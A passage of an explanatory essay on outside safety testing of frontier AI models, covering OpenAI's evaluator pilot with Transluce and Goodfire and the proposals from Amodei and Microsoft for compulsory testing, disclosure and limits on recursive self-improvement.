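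The limit on Transluce may be the most serious. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public won't see the results. Such models are often more capable than those on sale. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full report. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

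Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and likens its role to contract work. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment for the pilot and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

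### Should testing be compulsory?

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. In the last weeks of 2026, leaders of two large AI companies asked for laws that would not depend on companies' consent.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes legislation built on five principles. Three are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. The other two concern speed. One is a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

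He also argues for voluntary action. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. This probably works for things that make an employer look good, such as publishing a risk report, but it gives companies no reason to publish their failures.

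Microsoft's proposals of 8 December go further on testing. Government tests would be compulsory before the most advanced models are released, and independent testers and the company's own staff would do the rest of the testing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that voluntary disclosure requirements weren't enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-2027 officials would be able to halt a frontier release. *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists the other main steps, including legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and a duty on cloud companies to know who is using AI models. That duty would apply to Microsoft itself, which is a large cloud company.

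David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that established companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. A law covering everyone who trains a model could well have that effect, but the risk is smaller if the law applies only at the frontier, where training already costs more than a start-up can afford. Much would depend on where Congress set the threshold and whether the threshold moved as computing became cheaper.

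A more practical objection is that the US testing centre is small and its leadership unstable. If the law forbids a release until officials have finished, an understaffed office will either delay safe models or approve models without testing them properly. Microsoft wants governments to invest in testing and build on methods that companies already use, but still make the final decisions themselves. This would be quicker than starting from nothing, but officials would have to be careful not to adopt the industry's blind spots.

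Compulsory disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for faults. In the invented example, a firm that must report every fault it finds loses 3 units each time, and it can avoid this loss by testing less. A law that requires disclosure therefore needs to require testing as well, preferably by someone who doesn't lose from a bad result. Government testers meet that condition better than auditors the company hires.

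Constantin reports that one of Microsoft's proposals would bar companies from building AI to break encryption. This conflicts with Goldwasser's argument that defenders need such attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI found the recent weaknesses by testing what their models could do in this area. The ban would need a clear exemption for defensive research, with rules on whom researchers must tell about their findings.

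The public wouldn't learn anything from compulsory testing alone. In the summary of its plan, Microsoft asks governments to make test evidence easier to compare and reuse across borders, but doesn't ask them to publish it. A law could require the tester to publish its results within a fixed period after a model's release. For each passage removed, the tester would have to state whether the reason was a trade secret, dangerous knowledge, candour or legal exposure, and when that reason would expire.
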